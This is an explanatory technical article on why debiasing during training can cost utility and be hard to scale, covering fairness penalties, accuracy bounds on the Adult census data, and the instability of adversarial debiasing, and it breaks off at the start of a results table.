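# Why debiasing during training can cost model utility and is hard to scale to large language models

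## What in-training debiasing is and why it is said to be costly

In-training debiasing is a family of methods that make a machine-learning model less biased by changing how it learns. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps called gradient updates, which lower a measure of error called the loss. In-training debiasing alters these updates so that the finished model's outputs depend less on a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race, religion or disability that should not unfairly influence them. Researchers who work on classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, usually call this in-processing.

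For example, a phone keyboard might use a language model trained on news articles to suggest the next word. After "The doctor said that", the model gives "he" four times the probability of "she". The developer wants to make the two pronouns equally likely there without making the model's other predictions worse.

Critics say that debiasing during training lowers utility, makes training unstable, and requires group labels, which the huge text corpora used to train language models lack. Utility is how well a model does its ordinary job, measured by accuracy for a classifier and by text prediction and benchmark scores for a language model. Group labels record which value of the sensitive attribute applies to each training example.

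### Four stages at which a developer can act

In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) sort remedies for bias by the stage at which a developer applies them. The keyboard's developer could change the data by adding a copy of each training sentence with "he" and "she" swapped (counterfactual data augmentation), or change the training itself, for instance by adding a term to the loss. Once the model is trained, the developer could leave its weights unchanged and add a rule that raises the probability of "she" during decoding, the step at which the model picks its next word. The developer could also use a separate program to replace "he" with "they" in the finished text, which is the only one of these remedies that works without any access to the model.

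Surveys divide these stages differently. Gallegos and colleagues place augmentation in the data stage, although developers often apply it by fine-tuning a finished model on the swapped sentences, which changes the weights. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) classifies augmentation by timing. It is "pre-model" when it covers the whole corpus before training starts, and "intra-model" when it is used to train an existing model further. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses three stages instead of four. It classifies a reinforcement-learning treatment of political bias in the language model GPT-2 as "post-model", whereas Gallegos and colleagues list that kind of treatment under training.

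It is useful to class a method as in-training debiasing if it changes the gradient updates that set a model's weights, because retraining consumes computing power and puts existing abilities at risk. Fine-tuning on augmented text meets this definition.

### The general loss and its variants

Most in-training methods fit one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × fairness term

The task loss measures errors at the model's ordinary task. The fairness term measures the bias that the developer wants to remove, and the fairness weight λ sets how much it counts. When λ is zero, the fairness term has no effect. As λ grows, the optimiser trades more task error for less bias. The formula allows for this trade-off but does not determine its size. If two sets of weights do the task equally well and one is less biased, the fairness term steers the optimiser towards the less biased one without increasing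 task error.

The fairness term comes in four main variants:

- **Penalty.** The developer computes the bias directly from the model's outputs or internal representations, for example as the gap between two probabilities, and adds it to the loss.
- **Hard constraint.** The developer sets a ceiling ε and asks for the lowest task loss at which the gap between groups stays at or below ε. Many algorithms do this by adjusting λ as they go, raising it while the gap is too large and lowering it afterwards.
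- **Adversary.** A second model learns to guess the sensitive attribute from the first model's output or internal representation. The first model's total loss falls when the guess fails, so the two models train against each other.
- **Reward.** A scoring model rates text that the language model has generated, and training makes highly rated text more likely. This suits open-ended writing, for which nobody has a simple formula for bias.

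In some fine-tuning methods, the developer picks example answers that are free of stereotypes and trains the model on them using the ordinary task loss, with no separate fairness term.

### A penalty on paired words

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, devised a penalty that fits the keyboard case. They took a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". At each position in the text, their fairness term is the average over all K pairs of the absolute log-ratio of the two probabilities:

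fairness term = (1/K) × Σ |ln( P(female word) / P(male word) )|

Suppose that in the training text "he" follows "The doctor said that" 8 per cent of the time and "she" 2 per cent. A model that fits the text gives the same probabilities, and its penalty for this pair is |ln(0.02/0.08)| = 1.39. If the model instead gives each word 5 per cent, the penalty is zero, but the average task loss at that position rises by 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.05), or about 0.019, because the probabilities no longer match the text. With λ = 0.1, the weighted penalty falls by 0.139, about seven times the rise in task loss, so equal probabilities give a lower total loss. The other words keep their probabilities, since the penalty depends only on the ratio within the pair.

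Qian and colleagues found this pattern in a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, which they trained on about 8.25 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) of *Daily Mail* articles. They measured utility by perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 117.8 without the penalty to 121.0 at λ = 1 and 123.2 at λ = 2. One of their bias measures, which compares the probabilities of male and female words after an occupation, fell from 1.447 to 0.111 at λ = 0.01 and to zero at λ = 1. When they combined the penalty at λ = 0.5 with augmented data, perplexity was 118.0, almost the same as the original 117.8, and most of the bias measures reached their lowest values.

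So debiasing did reduce utility, by under 3 per cent at λ = 1. Part of that loss comes from the measure itself, because perplexity on news text rises when a model stops reproducing the skew of news text, which is the change the developer wanted.

Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tried the same penalty on a far larger model, LLaDA-8B, which has eight billion weights and generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. They fine-tuned it on questions from Open-BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the text does not give the answer. The average bias score across 11 social categories fell from 0.171 to 0.025, where zero means no lean towards the stereotype. The model's scores on standard tests of instruction following, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics did not fall significantly.

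This result is evidence against the claim that debiasing during training reduces utility, but it is unclear how much the fairness penalty contributed, because fine-tuning on the same questions without it had already lowered the score to 0.030. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, so the result does not show that the model became less biased in other kinds of writing.

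### What surveys and official guidance name as the limits

Gallegos and colleagues treat computing cost as one of the biggest limits of in-training methods, which also require a model that the developer can train. They warn of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains further on a small dataset. They also object that every fairness term contains a definition of fairness that developers seldom state. The definition is usually that outputs should stay the same when one social group is replaced by another, which treats groups as interchangeable although the harms they suffer differ. They found very little experimental work comparing in-training methods with one another.

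Trhlik and colleagues have since compared four such methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on two models trained on much less text. An explicit debiasing loss reduced both bias and accuracy the most. Such comparisons are rare because, by the team's figures, one pre-training run of a BERT-style model takes more than 500 hours of graphics-processor time, and BERT is tiny by current standards. They propose testing ideas on small stand-in models that take about 30 hours to train.

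The compute problem is worse if debiasing has to happen in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) concludes that it does, based on an analysis of more than 780 saved training checkpoints. Bias appeared very early in pre-training, and later phases changed it only slightly. The conclusion may be too strong, given how far Saito and colleagues lowered one measure of bias by fine-tuning a finished model.

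The UK government rates the engineering trade-offs in its 2026 guidance *LLM Bias*:

| Technique | Compute cost | Added delay in use | Risk to utility | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Minimal | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Content filtering | Low | Low | Medium | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning on under-represented groups | High | None | Low | High |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Very high | None | Medium | High |
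| Agreement among several models | High | High | Low | High |

The guidance gives no measurements to support these ratings. Still, they suggest that the drawback of in-training methods is the computing they require rather than lost utility. Fine-tuning has the same low rating for utility risk as prompting, and a better rating for bias reduction. The extra computing is also needed only once, during training, whereas longer prompts slow down every request. The government nonetheless advises developers to start with prompts and to reserve changes to the model itself for critical applications.

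Guo and colleagues similarly estimate that modifying the training loss requires a full training run, which may be infeasible for the largest models, and that the result may not transfer to another architecture. They also consider this the most direct way to act on the source of the bias, while corrections to the output address its effects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists a drawback for each stage: repairing data can delete relevant information, in-training methods optimise a compromise between performance and fairness, and correcting outputs may leave the causes of bias in place.

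### Charges that began with classifiers

Much of the argument that in-training debiasing is unstable and needs group labels is older than today's language models. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, surveyed a literature that dealt mostly with yes-or-no decisions such as hiring or lending. They report that conflicting constraints can make training harder and less stable, and that adversarial training is often difficult to run reliably, in some settings because only a few examples have a group label. They also describe a different instability, in which a slight change in the training data greatly changes the results. One group of researchers proposed a fairness penalty to fix this second problem.

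The need for labels follows from how this literature defines fairness. Take a bank whose classifier predicts which applicants will repay a loan. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, here the share who do repay; say 60 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. Two criteria are common:

- **Demographic parity** requires the classifier to approve the same share of each group.
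- **Equalised odds** requires the same true positive rate in each group (approvals among those who would repay) and the same false positive rate (approvals among those who would not).

A classifier that never erred would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, because it would approve 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. How much accuracy a developer must give up therefore depends on the criterion and the base rates, even before they choose a training technique. To check either criterion directly, the bank must know each applicant's group.

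Language models rarely fit this scheme. Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, point out that such criteria require clear class labels and a count of each group's members under each label, which free text lacks. The word-pair penalty avoids this problem because it needs only a list of words and no facts about any person. But Qian and colleagues note that a gendered word such as "pregnant" has no counterpart to balance it against, and they expected racial bias to be harder to treat this way.

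Instability also looks different in a language model. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised the gender component of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They reported that the model became unstable once the fairness weight, λ, passed an optimal value. On their sample of news articles, λ = 0.5 lowered the average bias score from 0.51 to 0.34 and slightly improved perplexity, from 118.0 to 116.2. At λ = 1, the bias score was 0.62, worse than with no penalty, and perplexity was 120.6. The weight was badly chosen, but training did not break down as it can with an adversary. Evidence from classifiers therefore does not settle whether training a language model against bias is unstable or needs group labels.

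## Income prediction from census records: how much accuracy equal selection rates must cost

The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for fair classifiers, contains records from the 1994 US census and is distributed by the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, occupation and working hours. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the model predicts to earn over $50,000. Women and men in the data have very different base rates, so a developer who requires demographic parity, or equal selection rates, should expect to lose some accuracy.

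Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, ran an ordinary logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the 16,281 test records. Their counts give these figures:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 5,421 | 10,860 |
| Earned over $50,000 (base rate) | 590 (10.9%) | 3,256 (30.0%) |
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 (selection rate) | 445 (8.2%) | 2,759 (25.4%) |
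| Wrong predictions (error rate) | 385 (7.1%) | 1,891 (17.4%) |

Overall, the model was right about 86.0 per cent of people.

### A lower bound on the two error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity obeys this inequality:

error rate of women + error rate of men ≥ difference between their base rates

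The proof is short:

1. In either group, let FP be the share of members whom the model selects wrongly and FN the share whom it wrongly passes over. The selection rate minus the base rate equals FP − FN, because correctly selected people count towards both rates. The error rate is FP + FN, which is at least as large as the gap between FP and FN. So a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate.
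2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate, s. Going from the women's base rate to s and then to the men's base rate cannot be shorter than going directly from one base rate to the other.
3. The two legs of that journey are no longer than the two error rates, so the error rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

On Adult the difference is 0.191, so at least one group must have an error rate of about 9.5 per cent or more. The proof makes no assumption about how the developer built the classifier, so it applies equally to a fairness penalty, an adversary and a correction made after training. If the selection rates are only roughly equal, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the remaining gap.

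Even a predictor with access to every true label would have to make mistakes to satisfy demographic parity. It would make the fewest by raising the women's selection rate to 30.0 per cent and leaving the men's predictions unchanged, since men are the larger group. It would then select about 1,625 women, of whom 1,035 earned less than $50,000. Those errors are 6.4 per cent of all predictions, so accuracy could be at most about 93.6 per cent. Lowering the men's rate to 10.9 per cent instead would cause about 2,074 errors and reduce accuracy to 87.3 per cent.

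The most accurate solution has an error rate of 19.1 per cent for women and zero for men. A developer who wanted to minimise the higher of the two rates would select 20.4 per cent of each group. Both groups would then have an error rate of 9.5 per cent, and overall accuracy would be 90.5 per cent.

### Why the bound does not explain the losses in practice

The ordinary model's error rates already add up to 0.245, which is above the bound of 0.191. The bound therefore does not rule out the model reaching equal selection rates without making more errors.

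Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows how loose the bound can be. They trained a neural network against an adversary on a cleaned version of Adult, in which the base rates differed by 0.197:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap in selection rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
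| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With a fairness weight of 5, the network's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points and most of the gap in selection rates disappeared. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely narrowed the gap further. The theorem cannot explain that second loss, since the bound rose by only 0.004, and a badly chosen weight is a more likely cause.

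### What one changed decision costs

To find the unavoidable part of the loss, consider a single person. Let p be the probability that someone with this person's recorded details earns over $50,000. A prediction of "yes" is right with probability p, and a prediction of "no" is right with probability 1 − p. The most accurate model picks the likelier answer. Reversing that answer therefore costs, on average,

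|p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1| correct decisions.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived a general version of this rule, in which the total loss from a fairness requirement is the sum of these amounts over all the decisions it changes.

If 100 people each have p = 0.4, a model that rejects them all is correct for 60 of them. A model that selects them all is correct for 40, a loss of 20 correct decisions, or 0.2 per person. Selecting only 40 of the 100 would lose eight correct decisions. The expected loss from selecting a person instead of rejecting them is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 0.05.

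This is why the difference in base rates is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Suppose these 100 people are group B. Group A also has 100 members, but their details determine the answer completely, so 40 have p = 1 and 60 have p = 0. Both groups have a base rate of 40 per cent, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. Yet the most accurate model selects 40 people from group A and nobody from group B, and equalising the rates loses at least eight correct decisions. Conversely, if everyone in one group has p = 0.4 and everyone in the other has p = 0.1, the base rates differ by 0.3, but the most accurate model selects nobody and so satisfies demographic parity without losing any accuracy.

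Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, worked out the exact minimum error for the general case, which depends on how p is distributed within each group. When the two distributions are identical, demographic parity does not increase this error. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) adds that the trade-off is milder when the probabilities cluster near the cut-off that the fairest classifier would use.

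On the Adult dataset, equalizing selection rates by changing only the women's predictions would lower accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points. To match the men's selection rate of 25.4 per cent, the ordinary model would have to select 932 more women, but only 265 of the women it had rejected earned over $50,000. Even if it selected all 265, the other 667 selections would be errors, for a net loss of 402 correct decisions.

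Selecting fewer men as well, starting with those whose p is just above one half, usually loses less accuracy than only selecting more women. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity raises the cut-off for the group with the higher selection rate and lowers it for the other. The cut-off moves further for the smaller group, because changing that group's selection rate by one percentage point affects fewer people.

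Requiring equal selection rates lowers the best achievable accuracy by the same amount whether debiasing happens during training or at another stage. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that training can, in principle, produce the most accurate fair classifier if the loss function has suitable penalties for each kind of mistake. Any further drop in accuracy comes from the technique, the choice of model or a shortage of data.

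### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Critics of the trade-off have questioned the choice of fairness criterion, the labels researchers use to measure accuracy, and whether the loss matters in real applications.

Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds does not rule out a perfect predictor. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) showed that the lower bound on error falls to zero when a model's internal representations match across groups for people with the same true label. Zhang and colleagues used an adversary to bring a model close to equalised odds on the Adult dataset, and accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent.

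That fall shows that equalised odds can still reduce the accuracy of an imperfect predictor. If one group is harder to predict, the developer may have to make predictions for the other group worse. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which proposed the criterion, gives a lending example in which the classifier must treat everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. In that example, equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that requires only equal true positive rates. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some noisy data, no predictor that satisfies even equal opportunity can be more accurate than giving everyone the same answer.

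*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) concludes that demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, whereas criteria that match error rates often reduce it little or not at all. This fairly summarizes what a perfect predictor could do, but the lending example shows that it is too optimistic as a general rule.

Accuracy measures how often a model's predictions match the labels, so it can mislead when the labels are wrong. If past managers turned down qualified women, a hiring model that copies their decisions will score well on the records even though it wrongly rejects qualified women.

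Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated this problem with COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in a Florida county. They treated the recorded reoffending labels as true, sampled the data so both groups had the same base rate, then added bias to the labels used for training. They trained one model with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Fairer models scored worse on the biased labels but better on the original ones.

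The result depends on the groups really having equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the difference in base rates in the COMPAS records, enforcing parity at first reduced accuracy on the original labels, and improved it only once they had added enough label bias. In-training debiasing also failed when the training sample was unrepresentative, because the penalty over-corrected and made the model unfair to the other group. Calculating the penalty on a large, representative set of unlabelled records avoided this.

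Wick and colleagues found that reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, over-corrected on unrepresentative samples. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found that reweighing corrected for an unrepresentative sample but not for biased labels. A developer therefore needs to know how the bias entered the data before choosing a remedy.

*ABCFair* (2024) tested several fairness methods on real school-performance data that includes both a biased and an unbiased label. Fairness and accuracy conflicted on the biased labels but rose together on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best apparent trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels.

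*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) attributes the conflict to data that are more informative about one group than another. In its example, an exam measures ability less well in a disadvantaged group. Qualified candidates average 4 points in both groups, but unqualified candidates average 1 in the disadvantaged group and 0 in the other. Scores around each average have a standard deviation of 1, and half the candidates in each group are qualified. The most accurate pass mark is 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which wrongly rejects 6.7 per cent of its qualified candidates, and 2 for the other group, which wrongly rejects 2.3 per cent. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalises these rates but raises the group's overall error from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent, because more unqualified candidates pass.

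Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always a hypothetical "ideal" population for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified candidates in that population average 0 in both groups. But such a population exists for any dataset of this kind, so its existence is not evidence that the recorded data are wrong. Their practical suggestion, to collect better information about the group that is harder to assess, is more useful. In the example, a second test that separates qualified from unqualified candidates by one more point would lower the disadvantaged group's minimum error to 5.7 per cent.

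The objection about labels only partly applies to Adult. The label records what people earned, and a smaller share of women than men in the data earned over $50,000. If the goal is to predict income, parity introduces real errors. But if a developer uses income as a stand-in for skill or merit, the label may understate women's abilities, and lower accuracy against it may not matter.

**Losses in practice.** Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited resources:

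- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- housing inspections in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for school projects at risk of missing their targets on a crowdfunding site

The unadjusted models identified a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In the jail programme, for example, this share was 50 per cent higher among white people. Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs after training to equalise the shares across groups. Precision, the share of selected cases that were true positives, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

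This is good evidence that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy, but not that enforcing demographic parity or debiasing during training can achieve this. The programmes also had an advantage that Adult lacks, because each could help only a fixed number of cases. Every change swapped one person on the list for another, so the expected loss was the difference between their probabilities. Replacing someone at p = 0.52 with someone at p = 0.50 loses only 0.02 expected correct selections. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where resources are less scarce, or where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group.

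*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, offers a way to reconcile these findings. A trade-off is unavoidable if the most accurate possible model has unequal errors and nothing can improve it for the worst-off group. Many models in use are still short of that limit, so more data or a correction for known bias can improve both fairness and accuracy. Demographic parity does lower the highest accuracy possible on Adult, but a developer whose model is still improving may never notice the loss.

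### From yes-or-no decisions to generated text

Zhao and Gordon's theorem applies directly when a language model makes yes-or-no decisions that have a correct answer, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Open-ended writing usually has no correct answer, but the part of the proof about distances also holds for probabilities of words.

Suppose that in the training text "nurse" follows "She works as a" 6 per cent of the time and "He works as a" 1 per cent of the time. If a model gives "nurse" the same probability after both phrases, its errors on the two must add up to at least five percentage points. It will predict the training text less accurately, as happened when Qian and colleagues penalised unequal word pairs, but a user who asks it for a short story will not get a worse one.

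Zhao and Gordon showed that if a method removes sex or race from a model's internal representations so completely that those of two groups are indistinguishable, the theorem's bound applies to every classifier that relies on them alone. If a hospital used such a model to find breast cancer cases in medical notes, the classifier would have to flag the same share of notes about women and men, although the disease is far more common in women. Removing the attribute everywhere can therefore harm tasks in which it is medically relevant.

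The theorem does not apply to most of what people expect from a language model, such as grammar, general knowledge and arithmetic, because a model can treat women and men equally without giving wrong answers in any of them. If debiasing makes a model worse at these, the cause must be the training procedure or the data.

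## Adversarial debiasing of income and recidivism models: why training can fail to converge

Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model, the adversary, cannot infer a person's sex or race from its predictions. Two standard test datasets are the Adult income records and the COMPAS records on reoffending. Much of the criticism that debiasing during training is unstable comes from this method, because two models trained against each other can oscillate around a good solution or move away from it. Any accuracy lost this way adds to the unavoidable loss from the fairness criterion itself.

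### How the predictor and the adversary train

In the version that Zhang and colleagues applied to Adult, the first model, or predictor, estimates the probability that a person earns over $50,000. The adversary uses this probability to predict the person's sex. If the adversary receives only this probability, the predictor can defeat it only by approaching demographic parity. To aim for equalised odds instead, the developer also gives the adversary the true income label. The prediction then helps the adversary only if it contains information about sex that the label does not. In both cases, training the adversary requires group labels.

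Each round of training has three steps:

1. The adversary's weights change so that it guesses sex a little better.
2. The program computes two gradients for the predictor's weights. One, g, is the direction in which the predictor's task loss rises fastest. The other, h, is the direction in which the adversary's loss rises fastest.
3. The predictor's weights take a small step in the direction opposite to

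g − proj_h(g) − αh

Here proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h, and α is the weight on the adversary, corresponding to λ in the general formula. The first term improves the predictions, and the last term increases the adversary's loss. The middle term, the projection, keeps updates that improve the predictions from also helping the adversary.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the update is (0.5, 2). Moving against it lowers the task loss by 4.5 per unit of step size, but also lowers the adversary's loss by 0.5, so sex becomes easier to guess. The projection removes (1, 0) and leaves (−0.5, 2). The task loss now falls by only 3.5, and the adversary's loss rises by 0.5.

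Adversarial debiasing worked in a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues. The model's inputs were a person's group (0 or 1) and a score that tended to be higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave each input a weight of about 0.7. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the weights were about 0.6 for the score and −0.6 for the group. The negative weight cancels the part of the score that reflects group membership, whereas deleting the group column would have left that part in place.

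### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved that if training settles down, the adversary ends up no better off than a guesser that ignores the predictions. The argument compares the final pair of models with two simple alternatives, a predictor that gives everyone the same output and an adversary that pays no attention to the output:

1. The adversary has stopped improving, so its loss is no higher than it would be if it ignored the predictions.
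2. The predictor has stopped too, so switching to a constant output could not raise the adversary's loss any further.
3. Against a constant output, the adversary can do no better than to ignore it. Its final loss is therefore also no lower than that of the guesser in step 1, and the two must be equal.

The projection matters for the second step because it leaves only the part of g that is at right angles to h. That part and h cannot cancel each other, so the update can shrink to zero only if the adversary's gradient does. Without the projection, training could settle at a point where the task and adversary gradients cancel and some bias remains.

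The proof requires the adversary's loss to be convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that training converges, which they write is hard to guarantee in theory or practice.

Even then, demographic parity follows only if no other predictor could guess better than the adversary. Two thirds of the people in the Adult test set are men, so an adversary that always predicts "male" is right 66.7 per cent of the time. If an adversary never does better than that, it may have no information about sex to use, or it may have learned badly.

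### The smallest game that diverges

A game with two variables illustrates how convergence can fail. Let w be how strongly the predictions depend on sex, and u how strongly the adversary's guess depends on the predictions. The adversary's score is w·u. The predictor changes w to minimise this score, and the adversary changes u to maximise it. The solution is w = u = 0, where the predictions do not depend on sex and the adversary's guess does not depend on the predictions.

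If both players take a step of size η at the same time, the updates are:

- new w = w − ηu
- new u = u + ηw

Squaring and adding these gives (w − ηu)² + (u + ηw)² = (1 + η²)(w² + u²), because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), which is always greater than 1. At η = 0.1 the factor is 1.005, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they began.

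Training starts at w = 1 and u = 0. While w is positive, the adversary keeps raising u, and the growing u pushes w down. After 16 steps w is close to zero, but u has reached about 1.08, so w keeps falling and becomes negative. The predictor is now biased in the other direction, the adversary reverses its prediction, and the cycle repeats. A full cycle takes about 63 steps and ends 37 per cent further from w = u = 0 than it began.

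*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) used this game to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In these networks, one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper points out that random noise in the data does not cause the circling. If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the new w, they stay within a bounded distance of the solution but never reach it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners commonly train image-generating networks with alternating updates, although much of the theory deals with simultaneous ones.

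Gidel and colleagues also describe a fix called extrapolation. Each player takes a trial step, computes its gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so at η = 0.1 the players are about 145 times closer after 1,000 steps. The basic method doubles the number of gradient computations, but a variant avoids this by reusing the previous gradient. On a standard set of small photographs, their techniques improved two measures of image quality by 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier method.

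The toy game leaves out the predictor's ordinary task, which can hold training steady. Add 0.05w² to the predictor's loss and subtract 0.05u² from the adversary's score, which gives both a mild pull towards zero, and let the predictor count the adversary's score with weight α. With simultaneous steps, the spiral now shrinks whenever

(1 − 0.1η)² + αη² < 1

At η = 0.1, training converges if α is below about 2 and diverges above that. At η = 0.01, the limit rises to about 20. In both cases, αη must stay below about 0.2. A real task loss would usually pull w towards some biased value rather than zero, but this would change only the value w converges to and not the condition for convergence.

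The toy model also omits random batches of data, the adaptive step sizes of modern optimisers, and the many local minima in a neural network's loss. It therefore cannot predict when a real model will diverge. It does show that an adversary can make training diverge even when a perfect solution exists, and why the outcome can depend so sharply on the adversary's weight and the step size.

### What it took to succeed on Adult

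Zhang and colleagues' first attempts on Adult got stuck in local minima, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the intended equalised odds. It helped to increase α in proportion to √t, where t is the number of steps so far, so that the adversary's influence grew gradually. To avoid divergence, they shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, so the product of α and the step size fell towards zero.

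They also designed the adversary by hand. It could sharpen the predicted probability into nearly a yes or no, and they added a fixed amount to one of its weights so that it could not end up not using the predictions. They call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy" because the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

With these adjustments, overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The counts of right and wrong predictions show how the change affected each sex:

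| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The model came close to equalised odds, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. But its accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points for women and about 0.5 for men. Women made up a third of the test set but accounted for 191 of the 249 correct predictions lost, almost entirely because the model wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women.

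The false negative rates became equal because the rate for men rose. The debiased model missed 222 more high-earning men than the original and found only two more high-earning women.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality between groups by making results worse for one group without improving them for another. The false negative rates on Adult come very close to this. Whether the overall result counts as levelling down depends on what the predictions are used for. If a "yes" leads to a loan offer, the debiased model would make offers to 195 more women and 386 fewer men, so women as a group would gain, though mostly through false positives.

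*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) draws on an argument by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell that methods for enforcing fairness often level down. They proposed "levelling up" instead, in which the developer decides which harm matters, such as failing to identify qualified people, and sets a maximum rate of that harm for every group. On the Adult dataset, such a rule could leave the men's false negative rate at 36.7 per cent and require the model to identify 49 more high-earning women, which would lower the women's rate to the same level. This would also produce more false positives. Classifying everyone as a high earner would eliminate false negatives, so the developer still has to decide how many false positives to accept.

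One reply, in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, is to distinguish levelling down that a method causes from levelling down that scarce resources make unavoidable. A clinic with 100 places cannot admit more patients from one group without admitting fewer from another, whichever algorithm it uses. The Adult income dataset has no such limit, so scarcity does not justify the result there.

A second reply is that equality is a test for injustice. If a model overlooks qualified women more often because of past discrimination, the gap is evidence of a wrong, and people can object to it without believing that overlooking more men would improve the world. This answers the philosophical objection, but it does not justify a training objective whose score improves when the model overlooks more men.

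Other papers keep equality as the goal but add a minimum. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equal expected benefit with a minimum for each group, which makes levelling down the better-off group impossible. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) likewise suggests that each group's expected benefit should reach a minimum. It also warns that levelling down remains possible even if equality is no longer the ideal. For example, if the aim is for everyone to have enough, and a developer checks this by comparing the share of each group that does, the developer could equalise the shares by lowering all of them.

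Levelling down also happens outside adversarial training. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain advertisements. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not require the total number of views to stay the same. The adversarial objective has the same omission, because the adversary's loss does not distinguish between improving outcomes for women and worsening them for men. Only the task loss does, and a large α can outweigh it.

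### Collapse to a constant answer

The extreme case of levelling down is a useless model that gives everyone the same answer. It satisfies equalised odds perfectly because its true and false positive rates are the same for every group.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, saw adversarial training end up there. They trained small neural networks on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on COMPAS, with race. For each method they recorded the highest test accuracy among the models whose equalised-odds gap was below a threshold, and then tightened the threshold:

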